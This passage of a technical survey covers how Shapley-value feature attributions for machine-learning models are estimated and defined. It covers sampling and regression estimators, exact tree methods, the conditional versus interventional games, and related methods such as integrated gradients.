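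The number of draws a feature needs is proportional to its variance, so giving every feature as many as the one with the highest variance needs is wasteful. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko left it to future work to estimate the variances during sampling and adjust the number of draws to match. Their 2014 paper added adaptive sampling of this kind and quasi-random sampling, which replaces independent draws with points that cover the possibilities more evenly.

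Datta and colleagues used 37,000 samples for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. They relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of samples within a known range and so usually requires more samples than the normal approximation. Their stated formula for values between 0 and 1 is $\ln(2/\delta)/2\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error and $\delta$ the probability of exceeding it. It gives only about 18,400 samples, which is the right number for estimating a single probability, such as a rejected applicant's chance of acceptance with a random income. But each sample for a Shapley value is a difference between two decisions, which ranges from −1 to 1. Because this range is twice as wide, the formula must be multiplied by four, which gives about 74,000 samples.

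| Basis | Confidence | Assumption | Draws for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 99% | Variance 1 | 66,300 |
| Normal approximation | 99% | Variance 0.08 | 5,300 |
| Normal approximation | 95% | Variance 1 | 38,400 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 95% | Draws between 0 and 1 | 18,400 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 95% | Draws between −1 and 1 | 73,800 |
| Number that Datta and colleagues used | 95% | | 37,000 |

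The figure of 37,000 samples may come from an error. Hoeffding's inequality divides by the square of the range, but the version in the QII paper divides by the range itself, which gives 37,000 when the range is 2. The error hardly matters in practice, because 37,000 is close to what the normal approximation requires even in the worst case.

These numbers apply to one feature at a time. For a 95% chance that the estimates for all 13 features of the adult data set are within 0.01 of their true values at once, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 125,000 draws per feature.

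An error of 0.01 can also be too large. When each input of OR equals 1 with probability 0.9, both contributions are 0.005, so an estimate within 0.01 of the true value could have the wrong sign. The same problem arises with hundreds of features, because a change of at most 1 in the prediction is divided among them and each contribution is often very small. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

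### Convergence and running times

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested how quickly the estimates converge by comparing them with exact contributions on artificial data sets, which have few enough features for exact calculation. About 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably small error. With more than 10,000 draws per feature, every contribution in every test instance was very close to its exact value.

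Models that had learned little needed the fewest draws. On a data set of pure noise, logistic regression learned nothing and its score barely changed from one input to another, so a few draws were enough. A neural network that had overfitted the same noise needed many more because it had learned a complicated rule, even though its accuracy was no better than chance.

On an ordinary laptop of the time, computing an explanation with an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence usually took less than a minute. It took longer for a neural network on one data set and for boosted naive Bayes, which combines several naive Bayes models, on a few. For a data set of heart recordings with 279 features, explaining one prediction of boosted naive Bayes took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features. But the number of draws probably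 doesn't explain the long running time, because the variances they report for the heart data imply only about 18,600 draws in total, fewer than for the cancer patients. The model's slow predictions must have taken up most of the hour.

Datta and colleagues' running times also depend mainly on the classifier. With 37,000 samples, computing the Shapley values for one person took 6.9 seconds for logistic regression, 7.8 for a decision tree and 9.3 for a decision forest. It took 2,522 seconds (42 minutes) for a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, which computes many distances for every prediction. Average unary QII was eight to ten times faster to compute than the Shapley values on the three faster models, and the Banzhaf index took about as long as the Shapley value.

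### Kernel SHAP's weighted regression

Sampling orders uses each prediction for only one or two features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed an estimator, Kernel SHAP, that uses every coalition's worth for all the features together. It approximates the game with a simple sum, in which a coalition is worth the total of its members' values $\phi_i$, and looks for the values that minimise

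$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \neq N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)} \Big( v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N),$$

where $s$ is the number of features in $S$. This is a weighted linear regression. If it includes every coalition, the best-fitting values are exactly the Shapley values.

With two features, one can check this by hand. Both single-feature coalitions have the same weight, so the regression looks for two numbers that are as close as possible to $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ but add up to $v(N)$. The solution is to correct both by the same amount:

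$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(N) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

The term in brackets is the interaction between the features, so the regression gives half of it to each, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. For the young person with a high income, revealing age was worth 1/4, revealing income −1/4 and revealing both 1/4. The interaction is 1/4, and the fitted values are 3/8 and −1/8, as before.

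With more features, the weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. Among ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. While writing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that Charnes and colleagues had described an equivalent minimisation in econometrics in 1988.

In practice, the analyst runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee compared this with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size and found that Kernel SHAP reached the same accuracy with fewer predictions. The evidence is thin, since it covers one feature of one instance in each tree. They also ran Kernel SHAP with a regression technique that favours solutions with few nonzero values, which suits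 the tree that used only three features. The sampling method they compared it with estimated each feature separately, rather than all of them in a single pass, which would have needed fewer predictions.

A later variant, LeverageSHAP, keeps the regression but changes the sampling. As *RelShap* (2026) describes it, the analyst first picks a coalition size, with all sizes about equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), sampling on the order of $n \log^2 n$ coalitions is enough for LeverageSHAP and $n \log^4 n$ for Kernel SHAP, both of which grow far more slowly than $2^n$.

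### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Evaluating every sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features, usually makes the estimates much more accurate. In an order-based method, this means going through each order both forwards and backwards.

The interactions from the 2010 paper show why this works. Suppose a game has interactions between pairs of features but none among three or more. When feature $i$ joins, it adds its own effect and its interactions with the features that came before it. In the reverse order, it adds its own effect and its interactions with the features that came after it in the first order. The average of the two is its own effect plus half of each of its interactions, which is its Shapley value. One order and its reverse therefore give the exact Shapley values if the analyst knows each coalition's exact worth. *Shapley Values*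 (2025) proves this and an analogous result for Kernel SHAP.

Pairing each order with its reverse does not remove the sampling error from interactions among three or more features. Under three-feature parity, the order 1, 2, 3 assigns the whole change of 1/2 to feature 3, and its reverse assigns it to feature 1. Averaging the two orders gives features 1, 2 and 3 the values 1/4, 0 and 1/4, but the correct value for each is 1/6.

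Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. They split the worth of each coalition into an odd part, which changes sign when one swaps the coalition for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The odd part is

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big].$$

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part. This follows from the duality between revealing features and replacing them. The game $v$ and its dual $w$ have the same Shapley values, and the average of $v(S)$ and $w(S)$ is $v_{\text{odd}}(S)$ plus a constant. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, so the even part no longer distorts the estimates.

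They also point out that pairing does not guarantee an improvement, because 1,000 paired coalitions provide only 500 independent observations. But it reduced the error on every data set they tested.

### When exact values are possible

A fast exact method that works for every classifier is unlikely to exist. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the base value, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the base value. If there are $n$ binary features, the reference distribution is uniform and the classifier returns only 0 or 1, multiplying the base value by $2^n$ gives the number of inputs that the classifier accepts. When the classifier can be any logical formula, counting those inputs is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a large class of counting problems. All known methods for solving it take exponential time in the worst case. Computing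 exact Shapley values is therefore at least as hard. This is also true for a simple points system that accepts a case when its weighted total passes a threshold, if the weights can be arbitrarily large whole numbers.

An analyst who can only query the classifier may need all $2^n$ queries to be certain of the exact values. The classifier might return 1 for a single unknown combination and 0 for everything else. Until the analyst tries that combination, the results are the same as for a classifier that always returns 0. Sampling avoids this problem by allowing a small error, since a combination that is rarely drawn also has little effect on the averages.

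Knowing the model's structure can make exact calculation easy. Fumagalli and colleagues list exact algorithms for linear models, nearest-neighbour methods, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. The most widely used is TreeSHAP, which works on decision trees and sums of trees.

Additivity is what makes trees manageable, because the analyst can treat each leaf (an end point of the tree, with its own score) as a separate game. Compare the instance $x$ with one reference case $r$. A hybrid of the two reaches a given leaf only if it passes every test on the path to it. Suppose that $a$ features pass their tests only with the value from $x$, and $b$ features pass only with the value from $r$. The hybrid then reaches the leaf exactly when it takes the $a$ features from $x$ and the $b$ features from $r$. In a random order, one of the $a$ features makes the difference when it comes after the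 other $a - 1$ and before all $b$. Counting such orders gives its share of the leaf's score:

$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}.$$

By the same reasoning, each of the $b$ features gets $-a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. The analyst adds each feature's shares over all the leaves and averages over the reference cases. The amount of computation grows with the size of the tree and the number of reference cases, not with $2^n$.

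For the moving company that hires only men who can lift, one leaf has a score of 1 and the rest have 0. Compared with a woman who cannot lift, the hired man has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so being male and being able to lift each get 1/2. Compared with a man who cannot lift, he has $a = 1$, so being able to lift gets 1. Both results match the earlier table.

This calculation belongs to the interventional game. *Shapley Values* warns that TreeSHAP's results usually differ from those of the sampling methods, because TreeSHAP can also use the tree's structure to approximate the conditional game. Drawing more samples will not remove this difference.

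### The most accurate estimators of 2025 and 2026

Exact Shapley values for trees are useful even when the model being explained is not a tree. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) presents RegressionMSR, which trains trees to predict a coalition's worth from its members. The analyst computes the Shapley values of this substitute model, then uses sampling to correct for the difference between the substitute and the real game (*ConfoundingSHAP*, 2026). *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the most accurate methods were RegressionMSR, LeverageSHAP, Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling, which draws random orders.

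Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, also begins with trees but uses them to find the most important interactions. It then adds the odd ones, those among three, five or more features, to a regression like Kernel SHAP's. They tested it on eight models with about 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives the average squared error for four of them, which one can compare only within a row:

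| Data explained (number of features) | Coalitions | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer (30) | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey (79) | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime (101) | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

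In all eight tests, LeverageSHAP's squared error was 3 to 16 times lower than permutation sampling's, and OddSHAP's was at least nine times lower. The squared error of permutation sampling is roughly inversely proportional to the number of draws, so it would need at least nine times as many draws to match OddSHAP. With 10,000 coalitions, adding about 1,000 interactions to the regression made the error 6 to 62 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. Adding too many made the regression overfit, and the error rose again.

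The ranking of estimators depends on the model, so tests on tree models alone are a poor guide to accuracy on neural networks. A method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models but did much worse on neural networks, where such interactions matter. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks on data sets where this had been infeasible and used them to check several estimators. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, while a tree-based estimator did well on some data sets and badly on others.

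These estimators fix their sampling plan in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results so far to choose which coalitions to evaluate next. It maintains a statistical model of the game that includes a measure of uncertainty, and picks the pair of complementary coalitions that should be most informative about the Shapley values. On 14 games with up to 111 features, it had the lowest combined error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions. It sometimes needed about half as many coalitions as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Other estimators did better on some games with 20 or fewer features.

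Choosing the coalitions also takes time, about a minute with 2,048 coalitions and 15 minutes with 8,192 for the larger games. Rundel and colleagues found that this extra computation is justified if calculating the worth of one coalition takes at least a tenth of a second. When it took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner. Careful selection therefore has no benefit for a logistic regression that returns thousands of scores per second.

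### Averaging over the masked values

The recent benchmarks count coalitions rather than predictions and treat each coalition's worth as known. For tabular data, Fumagalli and colleagues averaged over 50 reference cases, so the 11,126 coalitions in the crime example require more than half a million predictions. Their "exact" values are exact only for those 50 cases. If an analyst wants to compare an instance with the whole population, an unrepresentative set of 50 introduces an error that evaluating more coalitions cannot reduce. Algorithm 1 avoids this error by picking a new reference instance for every draw, but this makes individual draws more variable.

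In the interventional game, the analyst can take replacement values from random records. The conditional game requires values drawn from their distribution given the features kept, and that distribution is usually unknown. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of estimating it. One is to take replacement values only from records that resemble the instance in the features kept. With many features to match, however, few records are similar enough, and accepting less similar ones moves the estimate towards the interventional one.

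Another option is to assume a type of distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and fit it to the data. In simulations by Olsen and colleagues, this was generally the most accurate option when the assumption was nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values, or a regression that predicts the classifier's score directly from the features kept. With ten features, fitting a separate regression for every coalition except the empty and full ones means training 1,022 models, but explaining further instances is then quick.

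## From these methods to SHAP and later attributions

SHAP began as an extension of the Štrumbelj–Kononenko method. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, argued that several other explanation methods approximate the same Shapley values. They did not mention QII in that paper, but they added it to these methods in their 2017 paper, where they also thanked Erik Štrumbelj and Yair Zick for feedback.

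### Six methods in one class

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. For a given instance, let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. An additive feature attribution method explains the prediction with a function of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $\phi_0$ is a base value and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. To compare $g$ with the classifier, one also needs a mapping $h_x$ that turns every pattern of zeros and ones into an input the classifier can score. This mapping contains the rule for masking. For a text, a 0 can mean setting a word's count to zero. For an image, it can mean replacing a patch with the average of the neighbouring pixels.

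Lundberg and Lee show that six existing methods give explanations of this form:

| Method | How it finds the attributions | What replaces a masked feature |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a weighted linear model to the scores of many masked versions of the instance | Depends on the data, for example a word count of zero |
| DeepLIFT | Passes the difference from a reference input back through a neural network | The feature's value in the reference input |
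| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Works like DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero | Zero |
| Shapley regression values | Shapley value | Nothing, because the analyst retrains the model without the feature |
| Shapley sampling values (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) | Shapley value, estimated by sampling | Values from the training data |
| QII | Shapley value, estimated by sampling | Values from the data set |

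In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee credit Shapley regression values to Lipovetsky and Conklin, but the paper's formula compares the predictions of retrained models for one instance. Lipovetsky and Conklin divided the $R^2$ for a whole data set among the predictors. The paper's formula matches the method that Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja published in 2009.

Lundberg and Lee describe QII as a broader framework that includes an independently developed sampling method nearly identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. The similarity holds for one person's score if both methods draw their replacement values from the same distribution.

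Belonging to the class is a weak condition, because any constant and any list of $n$ numbers define a function $g$ of this form. LIME and DeepLIFT therefore share little with the Shapley methods beyond the format of their output. Lundberg and Lee need further conditions to choose among the methods.

### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

They propose three:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions of the features that are present add up to the prediction $f(x)$.
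- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the instance gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its attribution must not fall.

Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom with the base value written separately. Consistency is the strong monotonicity that Datta and colleagues took from Young's theorem a year earlier. Missingness matters for a text that lacks a certain word, but it has no effect on a table row in which every feature has a value. It is weaker than the dummy axiom because it does not cover a feature that is present but never changes the prediction.

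According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties, so any other method in the class must violate local accuracy or consistency. DeepLIFT's attributions add up correctly, so wherever they differ from the Shapley values, they must violate consistency. LIME can violate either property because its weights are chosen by rule of thumb. With different weights, the same regression gives Kernel SHAP.

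The theorem is incorrect as stated because it omits symmetry, which Young's version requires. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as an assumption in 2016 but called it redundant in 2017. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Suppose the score is the product of three binary features, all three equal 1 in the instance, and masked features are almost always 0. A rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and gives each its marginal contribution has all three properties. Yet it assigns almost the whole change to feature 3, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a symmetry condition and proves uniqueness.

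Even the repaired theorem applies only "for a given simplified input mapping", as Lundberg and Lee write. The mapping determines the game, and the theorem determines how to divide the game's worth. For the man the moving company hired, being male contributes 0.375 with uniform replacement values and 0.05 with values from whole records. Each number is the unique solution for its own game, and the three properties give no reason to prefer either. The theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a given game's worth, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that the variety of possible games makes the uniqueness result meaningless. But the theorem cannot show that SHAP values are the only correct explanation of a prediction.

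The theorem also doesn't cover every method with SHAP in its name. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast approximation for neural networks, calculates Shapley values for small parts of the network and combines them layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, with a reference value of 0 for each. If the network starts by multiplying the first two inputs, they get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the first input gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. Both networks compute the same function, so the explanations differ only because of the order of multiplication.

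### From a conditional expectation to the interventional game

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional game. Most models cannot process an input with missing values, and the conditional distribution is hard to estimate, so they simplify the game's conditional expectation in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\big] \;\approx\; f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{N \setminus S}]\big).$$

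The first step assumes that the features are independent, which turns the conditional game into the interventional game of the earlier methods. The second also assumes that the model is linear, which justifies replacing the masked features with their averages instead of averaging the scores. For nonlinear models, this replacement can give very wrong results. If half the patients in a data set have a dangerously low temperature and half a dangerously high one, a model that detects abnormal temperatures flags all of them, but it would not flag a patient with the average temperature.

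Lundberg and Lee cite both earlier methods as examples of assuming independence. That description fits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 paper but not QII. Datta and colleagues deliberately break the correlations between inputs, so they use the interventional game to define influence rather than approximate it.

SHAP's definition and its usual computation therefore belonged to different games. One could improve the computation until it matched the definition, or decide that the computation had been right all along. Researchers soon argued for both. (Many papers call the two kinds of values observational and marginal instead of conditional and interventional.)

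### The case for giving unused features zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the computation. As in the earlier example, they consider two binary features that always have the same value and a model that uses only the first. For the instance (1, 1), the interventional game gives 1/2 to the first feature and 0 to the second, as querying the classifier did. The conditional game gives each feature 1/4, as retraining did, because learning either feature's value reveals the other's.

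The second feature's 1/4 is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than to the model, and in the conditional game the second feature adds something to the empty coalition. As Janzing and colleagues point out, people who use these explanations care whether the model depends on a feature, and the axioms no longer guarantee an attribution of zero when it doesn't.

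Janzing and colleagues' main argument is causal. They distinguish a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs. Age may affect income, or a third factor may affect both, but the algorithm's output depends only on its inputs. Setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, so the analyst should draw the masked inputs from their usual joint distribution without conditioning on the inputs kept. This requires no knowledge of how the true features affect one another. They say that the QII paper already contains all their ideas, at least implicitly, and that they wrote mainly to stop people from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. By then, SHAP's software for tree models had switched to the interventional game.

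Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from examples. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional game gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Suppose a model's score is $100x + y$, and the data consist of three equally common cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the case (1, 0), the conditional game gives $y$ an attribution of about 16, although a higher $y$ would have raised the score. This happens because the only case with $y = 0$ also has $x = 1$. The interventional game gives $y$ an attribution of −2/3.

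Sundararajan and Najmi also object to how the conditional game is estimated. If an exact blood pressure or cholesterol value occurs only once in the data, fixing it leaves just one record to average over, the instance itself. When this is true of every feature, the first feature fixed gets the entire change in the prediction, so all features get equal attributions whatever the model does. One can average over similar records instead, but they found that the attributions then depended on how similar the records had to be. This is a good reason not to estimate the conditional game directly from raw records, but it is not an objection to the game itself.

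Their claim that the conditional game violates linearity is mistaken. They explain the model $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, and then the sum $y^2 + x$ with both features, for a rare instance where both equal 5. The attribution of $y$ is 22.5 in the first case and 13.25 in the second. But if both features are included when explaining each term, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires. The example does show that adding an unused feature to the list can halve another feature's attribution.

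Sundararajan and Najmi prefer what they call Baseline Shapley, which is the single-reference game of Merrick and Taly. They prove that, apart from technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. One requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the attributions unchanged. The other requires that, if a model's score never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature's value never lower its attribution. Because these axioms apply to the model's function and not to a game built from it, the theorem also determines how to mask a feature once the analyst has chosen a reference case, but it does not determine which case to choose. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference case of the same age, so that the explanation attributes nothing to age, which the applicant cannot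 change.

### The case for realistic inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite side and developed better ways to estimate the conditional game. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports that Frye, Feige and Rowat objected to the interventional game because it evaluates the model on impossible data points. The model's scores there may be arbitrary, yet they affect the explanation of an ordinary case.

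Olsen and colleagues warn that assuming independence biases the estimates when features depend on one another, and so produces incorrect explanations. But they measure the bias against the conditional game, and so presuppose that the conditional game is the right one. They also report an argument by Covert and colleagues that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That argument is convincing if a coalition's worth is meant to be what an observer should expect after learning some of the features. An observer who learns that an applicant can lift heavy weights should conclude that the applicant is a man. But Janzing and colleagues want to know what happens when someone sets an input, and the observer's conclusion is irrelevant to that question.

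For a linear model, one can see exactly how dependence moves credit from one feature to another. Chen and colleagues use the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the instance (1, 1, 1). The interventional attributions are always 1, 2 and 3. Suppose that features 2 and 3 have correlation $\rho$ and feature 1 is independent of both. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ then raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, and the reverse. Averaging over the two orders gives

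$$\phi_2 = 2 + \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

As the correlation approaches 1, both attributions approach 2.5, although the model still gives $x_3$ one and a half times the weight of $x_2$.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, argue that the right game depends on the analyst's goal. An analyst who wants to be "true to the model" should use the interventional game, and one who wants to be "true to the data" should use the conditional game. They support each recommendation with one experiment.

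In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This illustrates the difference between the games, but it had to happen because the model is linear in the log-odds. A feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the average replaces it. The experiment also shows little about what applicants can do, since many could not move their features to the average.

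The second experiment concerns scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their interventional values, because the conditional game also gives credit to genes the lasso had dropped. But interventional values worked about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. This weakens the case for the conditional game when a researcher is free to change the model.

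Credit for unused features can also help detect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional game gave it credit once they added it to the list of features. Similarly, a sensitive attribute that a company has removed from its model could receive credit through its proxies. Such credit shows an association, which a simple correlation analysis can also find, but does not show that the model uses the attribute.

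Chen and colleagues were partly responding to Kumar, Venkatasubramanian, Scheidegger and Friedler, who had argued that having two approaches is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-based attribution. Choosing by purpose is a reasonable answer, but "true to the data" is an overstatement because both games divide the model's score. Neither can reveal a pattern the model missed, such as the parity rule that logistic regression could not learn.

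*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third game besides the conditional and interventional ones, which accounts for how the features affect one another in the real world. Suppose that gender affects lifting ability among the moving company's applicants and that no other factor affects both. If the applicant's gender is set to male, the chance that he can lift rises to 5/9, as in the conditional game. Setting his lifting ability leaves his gender unchanged, as in the interventional game. Being male therefore contributes 0.078 and lifting 0.422, compared with 0.05 and 0.45 in the interventional game and 0.028 and 0.472 in the conditional one. Gender gets more credit because the explanation now includes its effect on lifting, which QII deliberately excludes. However, the analyst has to know the causal relationships.

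*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) looks for a compromise by including the data density, $p$, in the game. The attributions then add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, where $x'$ is the reference case. A feature is guaranteed zero attribution only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. Weighting by density gives impossible hybrids little influence, but the attributions no longer add up to the difference between two scores, so they are harder to interpret.

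### Integrated gradients as a limit of Shapley values

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published integrated gradients in 2017 for models with a gradient, such as neural networks. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the instance $x$ and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

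These attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as they do in the single-reference game, but the Shapley value switches each feature from its reference value to its actual value in a single jump. Suppose we divide each jump into $m$ small steps, treat every step as a separate player and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. In a random order of all the steps, the features advance at roughly the same pace. As $m$ grows, the path approaches the straight line, and for a smooth model the result approaches integrated gradients. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method.

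Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a reference of (0, 0) and the instance (5, 1). Integrated gradients divides the change of 216 in proportion to the inputs, into 180 and 36. The Shapley value gives 170 and 46. For the minimum of the same two inputs, which changes from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives everything to the second input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the instance. Under their definition, the Shapley value should give each input 1/2, because the minimum is 0 if either input is still 0. They instead report 2.5 and −1.5, which result from leaving the masked input out of the minimum rather than setting it to 0.

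The straight line also avoids some unrealistic inputs. With a black image as the reference, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the picture, whereas the Shapley value uses pictures in which some pixels are black and the others keep their original brightness. But integrated gradients requires a model with gradients, so it does not work for a random forest, whose score changes only in jumps.

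### QII's ideas inside a neural network

Two of the inventors of QII, Datta and Sen, carried its ideas to neural networks with colleagues. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure the influence of neurons inside the network as well as of its inputs. They cut the network at some layer into two functions, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$ and $z = h(x)$ contains the activations at the cut. The influence of neuron $j$ is the average effect of a small change in its activation:

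$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right].$$

They keep QII's quantity of interest. It can be the network's score for one class or the difference between its scores for two classes, which helps explain why the network predicted one rather than the other. The distribution of interest, $P$, covers the inputs whose classifications the analyst wants to explain, such as one image or all images of cats. Unlike the reference distribution in QII, it does not supply replacement values. A derivative takes the place of random replacement, and there are no coalitions to average over.

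Leino and colleagues also take the opposite approach to QII on unrealistic inputs. One axiom they adopt requires influence to depend only on the model's behaviour on inputs that can occur under $P$, because its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. QII, however, has to query the model on artificial combinations of input values to separate the effects of correlated inputs.

The resulting numbers measure sensitivity and do not divide up a prediction. For the linear model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, the influences are 2 and −3 for every instance, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko's contributions at (1/2, 1/3) were 1 and −1. Leino and colleagues see no reason why influences should add up to the change in the output, and point out that not all power indices do. If $P$ is a single image, the measure can give zero to an important neuron when the score is flat around that image, a problem unary QII also has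 with OR. Spreading $P$ evenly along the line from a reference input to the instance solves this problem and gives a measure close to integrated gradients.

Leino and colleagues tested the method on VGG16, a network that classifies photographs. In one layer, the unit with the most influence on the difference between the network's "sports car" and "convertible" scores responded to the car's roof. They also built a detector for each of five classes by switching off all but the most influential neurons in a layer. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws, while the detector recognised 71%. For pelicans, the figures were 65% and 95%. None of the detectors gave false alarms. Detectors that kept the most active neurons instead recognised only 21% of the chainsaws and 79% of the pelicans, so a neuron's activity is a poorer guide to its role than its influence is. However, Leino and colleagues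 tried different numbers of neurons and reported the best detectors, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high.

### Conditional estimates and reporting in 2026

Researchers have continued to work on estimating the conditional game despite the objections of Janzing and colleagues. Training a separate regression for each coalition takes too long with large neural networks. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows without further training, so each coalition only requires giving it the relevant columns.

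Since nobody knows the true conditional expectations for real data, Olsen and Christensen measure how far each estimated expectation is from the model's actual prediction. The conditional expectation minimises the average squared distance, so lower numbers are better, and one can compare them only within a row:

| Data explained (number of features) | Assuming independence | Best earlier method | Best version of TabPFN |
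|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (8) | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

On the abalone data, which consist of strongly correlated measurements of shellfish, TabPFN was slightly more accurate than the best earlier method and took four minutes instead of twelve hours. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier method on an ordinary one. Olsen and Christensen write that where TabPFN is not the best method, it is only marginally worse, but on the wine data its error is almost twice that of the best method and not far below the error from assuming independence. The model in that test was a random forest, whose jumps TabPFN seems to approximate poorly.

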